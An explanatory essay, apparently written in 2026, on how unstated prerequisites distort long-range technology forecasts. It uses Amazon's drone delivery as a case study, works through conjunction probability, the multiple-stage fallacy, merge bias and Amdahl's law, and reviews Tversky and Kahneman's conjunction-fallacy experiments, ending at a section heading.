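# Hidden prerequisites in long-range technology forecasts

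## What a hidden prerequisite is

A long-range technology forecast estimates whether, and by when, a technology will exist or will change something, usually several years or decades ahead. Most such forecasts depend on several conditions that must all hold. A prerequisite is a condition without which the forecast event cannot happen, and a hidden prerequisite is one that the forecaster neither stated nor assigned a probability. A specialist may find the condition obvious, and the forecaster may have considered it privately, but a reader of the forecast cannot tell how likely the forecaster thought it was.

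### Parcels by drone

"Drones will deliver parcels across the city by 2018" is an ordinary forecast of this type. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then its chief executive, came close to making it in an interview with Charlie Rose on American television. In the broadcast script, CBS News' *Amazon's Jeff Bezos looks to the future* (2013), Bezos shows Rose a drone that carries a parcel to a customer and drops it. He expected drones to deliver goods weighing up to five pounds within half an hour, as far as ten miles from a warehouse. When Rose pressed for a date, Bezos ruled out anything before 2015 and thought "four, five years" possible, which means late 2017 or late 2018. He hedged only the date and said of drone delivery itself, "It will work, and it will happen".

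Bezos named two conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, had to write rules, and the drones had to be reliable enough not to land on somebody's head. Amazon also named technology and federal rules as the conditions in The Christian Science Monitor's *Octocopter*. Bezos did not mention cost or the consent of people living under the flight paths when he talked about drones. He did discuss cost elsewhere in the interview, telling Rose that Amazon had spent five years learning how to make grocery delivery "make financial sense".

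Permission took far longer than Bezos allowed for. Congress had told the FAA in 2012 to bring drones into the national airspace, and the agency is still working towards full integration (FAA, *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*). Delivery drones fly out of their operator's sight, which the FAA allows only by waiver (Kaye, 2026, *For Drone Deliveries in Flight, Local Policy in the US*). A 2024 law ordered the agency to write a general rule for such flights. The FAA missed the first deadline, published a proposal in August 2025 and then had until December 7, 2026 to finish. Four days before that deadline, the final text was still with the federal office that reviews regulations (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

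Safety is also still in question. Two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Arizona in October 2025. On November 20, 2026, another got caught in utility lines in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and crashed into a garage. The FAA is investigating.

DroneXL (2024) cited internal projections that each package would cost $63 to deliver by drone in 2025. Amazon was then charging Prime subscribers $9.99. The projections were made before the present expansion, so they are weak evidence about costs today. Subscribers now pay $2.99 on orders under $50 and nothing on larger ones, according to Amazon's announcement *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (Greenawalt, 2026). It is unclear whether the service can cover its costs at those prices. In ABC News' *Amazon set to expand drone delivery of lightweight packages* (2026), Forrester retail analyst Sucharita Kodali called it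 "still an experiment" and said that Amazon was still working out the economics.

Neighbours have influenced Amazon's drone deliveries more than the 2013 interview suggested. Residents of College Station, Texas, one of the two original launch towns, compared the drones to chain saws and leaf blowers. Amazon agreed to limit flights there to four an hour, and it left the town in August 2025. Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone noise sparks resident revolt in Texas*, reported complaints from Richardson, a Dallas suburb. In Portland, Oregon, councillors took up a moratorium on drone facilities after many residents emailed them (Quinn, *City council votes on drone moratorium request*, 2026), and Amazon suspended its plans for a site in the city.

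Amazon's drone delivery project in Italy is a clear example of a hidden prerequisite. Amazon completed its first test flights successfully and got on well with the aviation regulator, but then dropped the project. A spokesperson said in FLYING's *Amazon Reverses Course on Italy Drone Delivery* that the country's "broader business regulatory framework" did not suit the company's long-term aims. The regulator disputed this and linked the decision to recent financial events at Amazon, according to The Financial Express' *Amazon halts plans for drone delivery in Italy* (2025). On either account, a working drone and a willing aviation authority were not enough. DroneLife (2025) also concluded that aviation approval alone does not guarantee a commercial service.

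Some of the delay, though, came from a condition Bezos did state. He said Amazon needed the FAA's rules, but he expected them much too soon. Cost and consent seem so far to have limited where and how much Amazon flies, more than whether it flies at all.

### Possible, and in wide use

That last point depends on what the forecast is about. A forecast that something will be technically possible has different prerequisites from a forecast that it will be in wide use. Drone delivery was possible in the narrowest sense on the day Bezos gave his interview, since he could show it happening. A regular service in a few places needs more: permission to fly there, a drone that satisfies the regulator, and a company prepared to bear the cost. Amazon has run such a service for some time. In August 2026 it was flying from 11 American sites, each covering about 175 square miles, and it planned to reach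 nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year.

Drone delivery is still far from wide use. Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon isn't giving up on Jeff Bezos' drone deliveries dream* that Amazon drones had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 by August, while the company delivers nearly 20 million packages a day in the United States by all methods. Even if the drone count were just short of a million, drones would have delivered only about one package in 4,600 over those months.

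The list of prerequisites changes with the event being forecast. Amazon subsidises its delivery network with subscriptions and the fees it charges other sellers, so it can fly a few hundred thousand parcels at a loss. At $63 each, a million parcels a day would cost about $23 billion a year. Low cost is therefore optional for a small service but nearly essential for a large one. The need for consent also grows with scale, since a launch needs only one willing town and a national network needs hundreds.

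Wide use also depends on conditions that hardly matter in a demonstration. A drone needs a clear patch of ground to drop its parcel, and trees, landscaping and inflatable pools get in the way. Amazon mostly flies in suburbs for this reason and to avoid tall buildings, although Bezos had expected to reach a large share of people in urban areas.

### The probability that several things all happen

A conjunction is the event that several things all happen, and it is never more probable than any of its parts. Every future in which the FAA permits the flights and the neighbours accept them is also a future in which the FAA permits the flights, so both happening cannot be more likely than the FAA's permission alone. This is unintuitive because an added detail can make a story sound more plausible while making it less probable, as the essay *Burdensome Details* explains. Judging a conjunction more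 probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy, and professional forecasters committed it in a well-known 1982 experiment.

The rule needs care when the added detail is a prerequisite. If drones cannot deliver without the FAA's permission, then "drones deliver parcels by 2018" and "drones deliver parcels by 2018 and the FAA allows it" describe the same event and have the same probability. Spelling out a true prerequisite shows the forecaster what the event always depended on, without changing its probability. "Drones deliver parcels by 2018 and Amazon is the first company to do it" describes a narrower, less probable event, because another company might get there first.

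To put a number on a conjunction, a forecaster needs conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of A:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Doing the same again with a further event C gives the chain rule:

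P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In an invented example, a forecaster estimates the chance that delivery drones will be in wide use by a certain year. The forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that the FAA permits routine flights (A). If A happens, there is a 50 percent chance that the cost per parcel falls far enough (B). If A and B both happen, there is a 50 percent chance that enough towns accept launch sites (C). The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent, whereas a forecaster who considered only permission would have estimated 80 percent.

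The chain rule is exact however closely the events are linked, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier events. The most common mistake in multiplying the probabilities is to leave out this condition. It usually matters because the prerequisites share a common cause, a factor that makes them succeed or fail together. Drone noise is a good example. In Darlington, in the north of England, the local council granted only temporary permission for drone facilities because it lacked evidence about noise, and Amazon reportedly cut its planned flights from 21 an hour to 10. Fewer flights presumably also raise the fixed cost per parcel. A much quieter drone would improve the odds on consent, permission and cost together, so a forecaster who learns that one of these prerequisites has been met should raise the probabilities of the other two.

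The product in the example equals the probability of wide use only if wide use requires all three conditions and nothing else. An alternative route to the same outcome breaks that assumption by making a listed step optional. The FAA's waivers are such a route. Amazon has used them to run a delivery service for years without a final general rule, which a reasonable person in 2013 might have thought impossible. The rule may still be necessary for wide use, and it may not be sufficient, since industry officials in Aviation Week's *Waypoint* regard it as the starting point for commercial scale.

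### Two opposite errors

A forecaster who omits a prerequisite gets a probability that is too high. If the forecast is a date, it comes out too early, because the event can't happen until the last prerequisite is met, and that may be the one omitted.

The opposite error is to treat optional or linked steps as separate hurdles, which makes the forecast too low. A sceptic in 2013 might have said that Amazon would never run a regular drone service unless the FAA finished a general rule, big cities opened their skies and the service turned a profit. Giving each a 20 percent chance and multiplying yields less than 1 percent. By August 2026 none of the three had clearly happened, but Amazon was making thousands of drone deliveries a day, under waivers, in suburbs, with subsidies. Getting a low figure by multiplying the probabilities of many steps that are optional, linked or underrated is called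 the multiple-stage fallacy.

One forecast can contain both errors. A list of ten steps may include four that are optional and omit the one condition that determines the outcome. The mistakes then partly cancel, and the final figure may look sensible by luck.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than the record justifies. Someone who gives 95 percent to events that happen 60 percent of the time is overconfident, and so is someone who gives 1 percent to events that happen 15 percent of the time, even though a low number can sound cautious. Leaving out a prerequisite tends to make forecasters overconfident that a technology will arrive, and adding unnecessary ones tends to make them overconfident that it won't.

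### Why long-range technology forecasts are exposed

Any forecast can go wrong in these ways, but forecasts about distant technology are especially prone to them, partly because people describe the event by its outcome. "Parcels arrive by drone" describes a finished state and leaves out steps such as zoning hearings and waivers. Forecasting whether a bill will become law is easier in this respect because legislative procedure sets out the steps.

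The conditions also lie in different fields. Engineers can judge whether a drone can fly seven miles and avoid a crane, but permission is a question of aviation law, cost a question of warehouse operations, and consent a question of local politics. Few people know all of these fields well, and forecasters will most easily think of the obstacles in their own. Something similar happened at Amazon. Former employees told Herrera that the company at first treated the project as a technological problem and hired too few people who knew how to deal with regulators. In 2020 it replaced the project's founder with a former Boeing executive, many of the original staff left, and the work stalled while the new chief rebuilt the technical side.

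Feedback on long-range forecasts also comes late. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, and over a year can compare hundreds of stated probabilities with what happened. Bezos's forecast took five years to miss its date, and after thirteen years people can still argue about whether it has come true, depending on whether they think it meant that a service would exist or that it would be widely used. Few people make enough forecasts of this length to find out how well calibrated they are, and by the time an omission shows, the forecaster has often moved on to another job. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April 2026 that Prime Air expects to deliver half a billion packages by the end of the decade. That is about 7 percent of what Amazon now delivers in the United States in a year, and nobody can score the forecast until around 2030.

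## The arithmetic of missing, linked and alternative steps

Small errors in applying the chain rule can change a forecast substantially, as some invented examples show. Forecasting a date, or how much faster work will go, requires further calculations.

### Omitted steps

Suppose that the wide use of delivery drones by a certain year depends on seven steps, and that each has an 85 percent chance of success if all the earlier ones succeed. When n steps have the same conditional probability p, the chain rule reduces to

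P(all n steps succeed) = p^n

and 0.85^7 is 32 percent. Now suppose a forecaster thinks of permission, reliability, range and cost, but overlooks the consent of neighbours, clear ground for the drop and the country's business rules. Four steps at 85 percent give 0.85^4, or 52 percent. The forecaster has judged every listed step correctly and still thinks the event slightly more likely than not, when the odds are about two to one against it.

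Leaving out a step has the same effect as giving it a 100 percent chance of success. If q is the chance that all the omitted steps succeed once the listed ones have, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1/q. Here q is 0.85^3, or about 0.61, so the forecast is 1.6 times too high. The difficulty of the missing steps matters more than their number. Omitting three steps at 99 percent makes a forecast about 3 percent too high, while omitting one step at 20 percent makes it five times too high. Forecasters can therefore ignore most true prerequisites, such as a continuing supply of electricity, with almost no effect on the forecast.

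A project that requires many steps can be likely to fail even when each step is very likely to succeed. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the development of a new product as a typical case. If 14 independent steps each have a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is slightly less than even.

A forecaster who suspects that a list of steps is incomplete can include one more probability to cover whatever is missing. Four steps at 85 percent each, multiplied by 60 percent for the rest, give 31 percent, close to the right answer, although the 60 percent is a guess. This extra probability belongs only in forecasts built up from steps. A forecaster who starts from the share of similar projects that succeeded has already allowed for unforeseen obstacles, so lowering that share for each newly noticed prerequisite may count the same obstacle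 twice.

### Steps with a common cause

Suppose next that five steps all depend on whether engineers can build a much quieter drone. Each step has a 95 percent chance of success if they can and a 40 percent chance if they can't. The two cases are equally likely, and within each case the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chances of the others.

A forecaster who considers each step separately will correctly give it the average, 67.5 percent. Multiplying five of these averages gives 14 percent, which is much too low. The right method is to multiply within each world and then take the average:

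P(all five) = 0.5 × 0.95^5 + 0.5 × 0.40^5 = 0.39

Almost all of the 39 percent comes from the favourable world. Each success is evidence that the forecaster is in that world, so the probability of being there rises from 50 percent at the start to 70 percent after one success and 97 percent after four. The chance of completing the next step therefore rises too, from 67.5 percent for the first step to 79, 87, 91 and 93 percent for the next four. Multiplying these five chances also gives 39 percent.

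Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher and writer who named the multiple-stage fallacy, argues that even forecasters who know they should raise the later probabilities raise them too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one. He offers no data for this, but a forecaster who raised each of the four later steps only to 75 percent would get 21 percent for the whole, a little over half the right figure.

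Often a forecaster has a probability for each step and no idea how the steps are linked. Risk analysts have the same problem with machinery, where one fire or flood can disable several parts at once. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, reviewed ways of handling it for Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre. They note that failures from a common cause can often outweigh the random failures of individual parts, and they count the belief that analysts may ignore such links among the field's "pernicious myths". If p1 to pn are the probabilities of the steps, each taken on its own, the probability that all of them succeed must lie within these bounds:

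max(0, p1 + p2 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n succeed) ≤ min(p1, p2, …, pn)

The upper bound holds because the chance that every step succeeds cannot exceed the chance of the least likely step. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the steps' chances of failing. George Boole knew the rule for two events in 1854, and in 1935 Maurice Fréchet proved that nobody can narrow the bounds without information about how the steps are linked.

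For five steps at 67.5 percent each, the chance that all succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 67.5 percent, a range too wide to be a useful forecast. If success at some steps can never reduce the chance of success at the others, the lower bound rises to the product of the probabilities, 14 percent. The bounds are also much tighter when every step is likely. Ten steps at 97 percent each have between a 70 and a 97 percent chance of all succeeding, however they are linked.

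Prerequisites can also hinder each other, for example by competing for the same engineers or money. Two steps that each have a 60 percent chance of success have a 36 percent chance of both succeeding if they are independent, but as little as 20 percent if they conflict. Multiplying the separate probabilities makes the forecast too high when steps conflict.

### The latest of several dates

Forecasts of dates are subject to a similar effect. Suppose that an event has four prerequisites and that each has an even chance of being in place within five years. People work on all four at once, and the four are independent. Each also has the same chance of falling into place in any year, however long the wait has already been. Waiting times of this kind follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The chance that one prerequisite is in place by year t is 1 − 2^(−t/5), which is 50 percent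 at year five and 75 percent at year ten. The event has to wait for the slowest of the four, so

P(all four in place by year t) = (1 − 2^(−t/5))^4

At year five this is only 6 percent. It reaches 50 percent after about 13 years, although each prerequisite has a median of five.

An appendix to *The Random Walk of High Frequency Trading* (2014) derives the general formula and gives the average wait. The average wait for all four prerequisites is the average wait for one multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4. This is because the first of the four to arrive takes a quarter of the average wait for one, the next takes another third, the next another half, and the last the full time, on average. If the median wait for one is five years, the average is 7.2 years, and the average wait for all four is 15 years.

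Each extra prerequisite adds less delay than the one before. The median is 8.9 years for two prerequisites, 11.4 for three, 13.3 for four and about 18 for eight. A forecaster who overlooks two of four prerequisites therefore gives a date more than four years too early.

Steps that must happen in sequence take much longer. For example, Amazon could not learn how neighbours would react to regular drone flights until the regulator let it fly. If each of the four steps can begin only when the previous one is complete, the median total wait is about 26 years. Adding the four medians gives 20 years, which is too short because a slow step can overrun by decades, while a quick one can save only a few years.

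| Years from now | One prerequisite in place | All four, pursued in parallel | All four, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6% | under 1% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% | 5% |
| 15 | 88% | 59% | 16% |
| 20 | 94% | 77% | 30% |
| 30 | 98% | 94% | 60% |

Project managers call the extra risk where parallel paths meet "merge bias". The Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal programmes, gives an example in *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*. A building is complete only when two tests have finished, and each test has a 60 percent chance of finishing on time. The building therefore has a 36 percent chance of being complete on time, and a third test at 60 percent would cut this to 22 percent.

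GAO's real example is a Coast Guard ship, the third National Security Cutter. In February 2011 its construction schedule still contained 3,920 activities, and 57 of them led directly into the milestone that most worried the shipbuilder. Nobody had analysed the schedule risk, because the contract did not require it, and a management review two months earlier had identified just one risk. GAO does not give the probability that each of the 57 activities would finish on time. If each had a 99 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of reaching the milestone on time would have been 56 percent.

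The same bias affects PERT, a widely used method for estimating when a project will finish. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a project whose manager would have thought it had a very good chance of finishing on time when its chances were very poor. The bias is large when several parallel paths have similar expected lengths and very uncertain durations.

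The uncertainty of the durations matters as much as the number of paths. The exponential distribution is an extreme assumption for a technology on which people make steady progress, because it implies that ten years of work leave the expected remaining time unchanged. If each of the four dates instead follows a bell curve centred on year five, with a standard deviation of one year, the median for completing all four is about six years, compared with 13 under the exponential assumption. Common causes also reduce the delay. If the same breakthrough delivers all four prerequisites at once, the median stays at five years.

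### Timid estimates and second routes

The errors so far mostly make forecasts too high or too early. A forecaster who lists the right steps and conditions each one properly can still end up far too low by being slightly too cautious about every step. If each of ten steps truly has a 97 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.97^10, or about 74 percent. If the forecaster lowers each estimate to 85 percent, which may feel prudent, the result is 0.85^10, or about 20 percent.

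Giving a step a probability of 85 percent instead of 97 percent multiplies its estimated chance of failure by five, from 3 to 15 percent, though the error looks small. It therefore helps to count expected failures. Ten steps at 85 percent imply an average of 1.5 failures, if the forecaster could observe all ten, compared with 0.3 at 97 percent. A forecaster who would be surprised by even one failure has set the 85 percent estimates too low.

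Yudkowsky argues that people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages. In 2015, for example, Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance at 50 percent for each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is greatest for people who have read a lot about overconfidence, because they hesitate to write 90 percent or more even where the evidence supports it, and so become overconfident that the event won't happen.

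Splitting a step into smaller ones has a similar effect. Suppose a step with an 85 percent chance consists of three smaller steps, and the forecaster gives each one 85 percent as well. The estimate for the original step then falls to 61 percent, although the step itself has not changed. To preserve the original estimate, the three parts would need about 95 percent each.

An alternative route can also make a forecast too low if the forecaster ignores it. Suppose that a step can succeed in either of two ways, with probabilities a and b. If the two are independent, the step fails only when both fail:

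P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a step has two independent routes, each with a 60 percent chance of working, the step has an 84 percent chance of succeeding. Four independent steps with one such route each have a 13 percent chance of all succeeding, and adding a second route to every step raises that to 50 percent. Two separate four-step plans have only a 24 percent chance that at least one succeeds, because a single failure ruins a whole plan. The FAA's waivers replaced one step, the general rule, so Amazon could keep everything else it had built.

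Alternative routes help less when they share a prerequisite. Suppose two routes need the same battery, which has a 75 percent chance of working, and each route has an 80 percent chance of succeeding if it does. Each route then has a 60 percent chance overall. The chance that at least one works is 0.75 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or 72 percent, compared with 84 percent if the routes were independent. Ferson and colleagues' formulas give a range of 60 to 84 percent for any two positively linked routes at 60 percent each. Positive links lower the chance that at least one of several routes works, but they raise the chance that a series of required steps all succeed.

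Multiplying many steps is therefore not a mistake in itself. Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because one path seemed far more likely than any other. If he was right, the omission barely changed his estimate. A second, independent route with a 2 percent chance of working raises a step's probability from 60 percent to only about 61 percent.

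### Speeding up part of the work

Some forecasts start from a speed-up. A new tool does one kind of work ten times faster, so the forecaster expects the finished technology in about a tenth of the time. The rest of the work is a hidden prerequisite here, and it still takes as long as before. If a fraction f of the original time goes on the part that the tool accelerates, and the tool makes that part s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

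speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 80 percent, a tenfold acceleration makes the whole project 3.6 times faster, and a hundredfold acceleration makes it 4.8 times faster. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the project would be only five times faster, because the other 20 percent would remain.

This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Amdahl (1967), which contains no equations, used the idea to argue against relying on many processors working in parallel. About 40 percent of executed instructions were housekeeping, such as managing data, which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the speedup to between five and seven times.

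In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), Gustafson objected that the formula assumes a fixed amount of work. Users with a faster computer usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time, and the sequential part hardly grows. He and his colleagues at Sandia ran three engineering simulations on 1,024 processors, with sequential parts of 0.4 to 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula gives gains of roughly 110 to 200 times for a problem of fixed size, but they reported gains of 1,016 to 1,021 times by letting the problems grow with the machine. If s' is the sequential share of the time on the new machine, p' the parallel share and N the number of processors, the gain is s' + p' × N. If 20 percent of that time goes to sequential work and 80 percent to work that runs ten times faster, the gain is 8.2.

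Amdahl's formula suits a fixed task, such as getting one drone design through one set of safety tests, while Gustafson's suits a forecast of how much work people will do in a given time, provided that the extra work is useful. Running eight times as many flight simulations, for example, will not get a company an earlier zoning hearing.

Both formulas now appear in discussions of AI. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to chip design. If writing the design code takes 20 percent of the time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster, and even instant coding would raise that only to 1.25. The 20 percent is an assumption, and the paper adds that real workflows are not serial. Writing code faster may save no time if the code would have been ready before a scheduled review anyway. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats the novel part of a task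 as Amdahl's sequential fraction and cites Gustafson as the counterpoint.

The ceiling also depends on whether more of the fast work can make up for the slow work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which machines do a share α of the tasks and humans do the rest. With unlimited computing, research capacity can rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

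times what the humans could do alone. Here σ, which is below 1, measures how easily one kind of work substitutes for another. When σ is zero there is no substitution, and automating 80 percent of the tasks gives Amdahl's fivefold limit. At a σ of 0.5 the limit is 25 times. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much of the research AI will automate and still differ by a factor of five about the most it could achieve.

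### Telling which calculation applies

The final figure does not show which error a forecast contains. Ten steps at 85 percent each multiply to about 20 percent, whether 85 percent is accurate or too low and whether or not the list is complete. To find the error, forecasters need to know how the steps work and how they depend on one another.

| Calculation | Error it exposes | What the forecaster must know |
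|---|---|---|
| Omitted steps | Probability too high | Whether an unlisted condition is both necessary and uncertain |
| Common cause | Probability too low when steps succeed or fail together, too high when they conflict | What could affect several steps at once, and whether each estimate already assumes the earlier successes |
| Latest of several dates | Date too early | Which steps can run in parallel, how uncertain each date is and whether the dates are linked |
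| Timid estimates and second routes | Probability too low | How often similar steps have succeeded, and whether another route could replace a listed step |
| Amdahl's law | Progress too fast | How much of the time goes on work that stays slow, whether other work can replace it and whether the amount of work is fixed |

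## Experiments in which experts judged combined events

Forecasters often judge the probability of a combined event by intuition instead of using the chain rule. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether such judgements respect the rule that a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. People often break this rule, even when they know the subject well, though psychologists disagree about how many of these answers are real errors of reasoning.

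### Forecasters in Istanbul

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe an experiment on 115 participants in the Second International Congress on Forecasting, held in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. The two groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

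The geometric mean of the estimates, which limits the influence of a few high answers, was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the suspension together. The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They gave a probability of 0.22 percent to a 30 percent fall in American consumption, and 0.36 percent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this gap was smaller because anyone who imagines such a fall thinks of a price rise anyway.

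An invasion of Poland was one possible cause of a break in relations, not a prerequisite for it, so the break alone had to be more probable than the two together. To make the averages consistent, the lower one would have to rise, or the higher one fall, by a factor of at least 3.4. The experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Reading about an invasion may have led forecasters to overestimate the probability. Or those who read the short version may never have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14 percent was too low because it left out one way the break could happen.

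This ambiguity leads to an important objection. Separate groups read the two versions, so the longer one supplied information, and no individual forecaster gave inconsistent answers. Tversky and Kahneman partly allow for this by reserving "conjunction fallacy" for people who compare the two statements directly and calling a difference between groups a "conjunction error". They also argue that separate groups are the more realistic test, because analysts outside the laboratory usually consider one target event at a time. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that the design also prevents a misreading, since nobody who read only the short statement could have taken it to mean a suspension without an invasion.

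### Doctors and students of statistics

In other experiments the same people judged both statements. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising internists from New England short clinical cases and lists of symptoms to rank by probability. One patient was a 55-year-old woman with blood clots in her lungs. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition, but partial paralysis is very unusual. The list included both partial paralysis alone and partial paralysis with shortness of breath. Across five such cases, an average of 91 percent of the doctors' rankings put the pair above the unusual symptom alone.

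The doctors' rankings would have been reasonable if they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean that the patient had no other symptom, but the instructions said that a patient could have several of the conditions, and 60 of the 62 doctors the researchers asked had understood this. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors their own inconsistent answers, none defended them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. Younger doctors have made the same error. In *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, 68.6 percent of the residents broke the rule on a clinical problem.

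Training in statistics helped only in some conditions. In the best-known test, participants read a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. One described her as a bank teller, and a longer one as both a bank teller and an active feminist. Among undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89 percent ranked the longer statement as more probable. So did 85 percent of 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics.

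The trained students did much better when the other six statements were removed. With only the two statements about the bank teller to rate, 82 percent of undergraduates still rated the longer one higher, compared with 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Training apparently helped people apply the rule once they saw that one event contained the other. Published forecasts rarely make this relationship so clear, because forecasters seldom list "the technology arrives" beside "the technology arrives in this particular way".

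Tversky and Kahneman also tested a sports forecast. In October 1980 they asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the next Wimbledon final. Of the 93, 72 percent thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Borg did reach the final, where he won the first set and lost the match, the outcome they had ranked least likely.

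### What reduced the errors

Attempts to make people notice the error in the Linda problem had modest success. When Tversky and Kahneman showed undergraduates an argument for each answer, 65 percent preferred the invalid one, which relied on Linda's resemblance to a feminist. Asking people to place a hypothetical $10 bet on one of the two statements reduced the error rate to 56 percent.

Changes to the question reduced errors much more in a problem about heart attacks. Students estimated what percentage of the men in a Canadian health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. In the original version, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group than for the first, which is impossible. Tversky and Kahneman then tried two changes, separately and together.

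| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Original, in percentages | 65% |
| Students first estimate the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Students estimate numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Both changes | 11% |

Forecasters can copy the first change by estimating each part of an event before the whole. Counting is harder to copy because there is no group of 100 to picture for a technology that arrives only once. A forecaster could instead ask how many of 100 comparable projects got through a given step, if enough exist.

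### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman's main explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one asked. They judge how well Linda fits each description, or how strongly a cause would produce an effect. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a suspension of relations, and this high conditional probability may have raised the estimate for both events together.

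Another experiment on heart attacks supports this account. Undergraduates read about a Mr F., chosen at random by a health survey, and 58 percent judged him more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The researchers then moved the age to an unrelated man, Mr G. Only 29 percent thought it more likely that Mr F. had had a heart attack and Mr G. was over 55 than that Mr F. had had a heart attack. The two separate facts were as probable as before, but Mr G.'s age did not help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

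A plausible cause also makes an outcome easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman found that naming a motive raised the judged probability of a crime when the motive was reasonable and fairly likely but did not immediately come to mind. In a memory test, students listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing" in a minute, but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has "n" there.

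People may also average probabilities when they should multiply them. Someone who gives an invasion a 5 percent chance and a suspension a 0.1 percent chance, then averages them, gets about 2.5 percent for both happening, but the chance of both cannot exceed 0.1 percent. Averaging would distort the estimate even more for a long list of steps. In the earlier drone example, each of the seven steps has an 85 percent chance of success, so the average is also 85 percent, but the chance that all seven succeed is 32 percent.

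Averaging cannot explain every case, because an average cannot exceed the highest probability being averaged. In one problem, 48 percent of 96 Stanford undergraduates thought a runner was more likely to both run a fast second half-mile and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one. Tversky and Kahneman think averaging may still cause some errors, particularly when people are given the component probabilities as numbers.

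Random error is another possible cause. People with sensible beliefs might report them inconsistently, and two close estimates could then come out in the wrong order. But errors that are equally likely in either direction should reverse the order for at most about half the people, far fewer than the 91 percent of doctors who reversed it. Tversky and Kahneman therefore reject this explanation. Random error might still explain part of the Istanbul result, because estimates close to zero have more room to err upwards than downwards, and people may make more errors when judging a longer statement.

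### Bets on chains of events

Intuition also fails when people know the exact odds of every step. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a series of them. Tversky and Kahneman, in their 1974 article, give the bets as draws of marbles from a bag, with each marble going back before the next draw:

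- The simple bet wins if one marble is red, from a bag in which half are red. The chance is 50 percent.
- The chain wins if seven marbles in a row are red, from a bag in which 90 percent are red. The chance is 0.9^7, or 48 percent.
- The bet with several chances wins if at least one of seven marbles is red, from a bag in which 10 percent are red. The chance is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52 percent.

Most people preferred the chain to the simple bet, and the simple bet to the one with several chances, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, or adjusting too little from a starting number. People start from the 90 percent chance of drawing one red marble in the chain and do not come down far enough, or from the 10 percent chance in the bet with several chances and do not go up far enough. The same article reports that high school students had five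 seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median answer was 2,250, while students who saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

Anchoring should make a technology forecast too high when every prerequisite on a list must be met, and too low when any one of several routes would be enough, as in the bet with several chances. The bets show the direction of each error better than its size, because someone who prefers a 48 percent chance to a 50 percent chance need only have misjudged the chances by slightly more than two points.

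### Do people misread the question?

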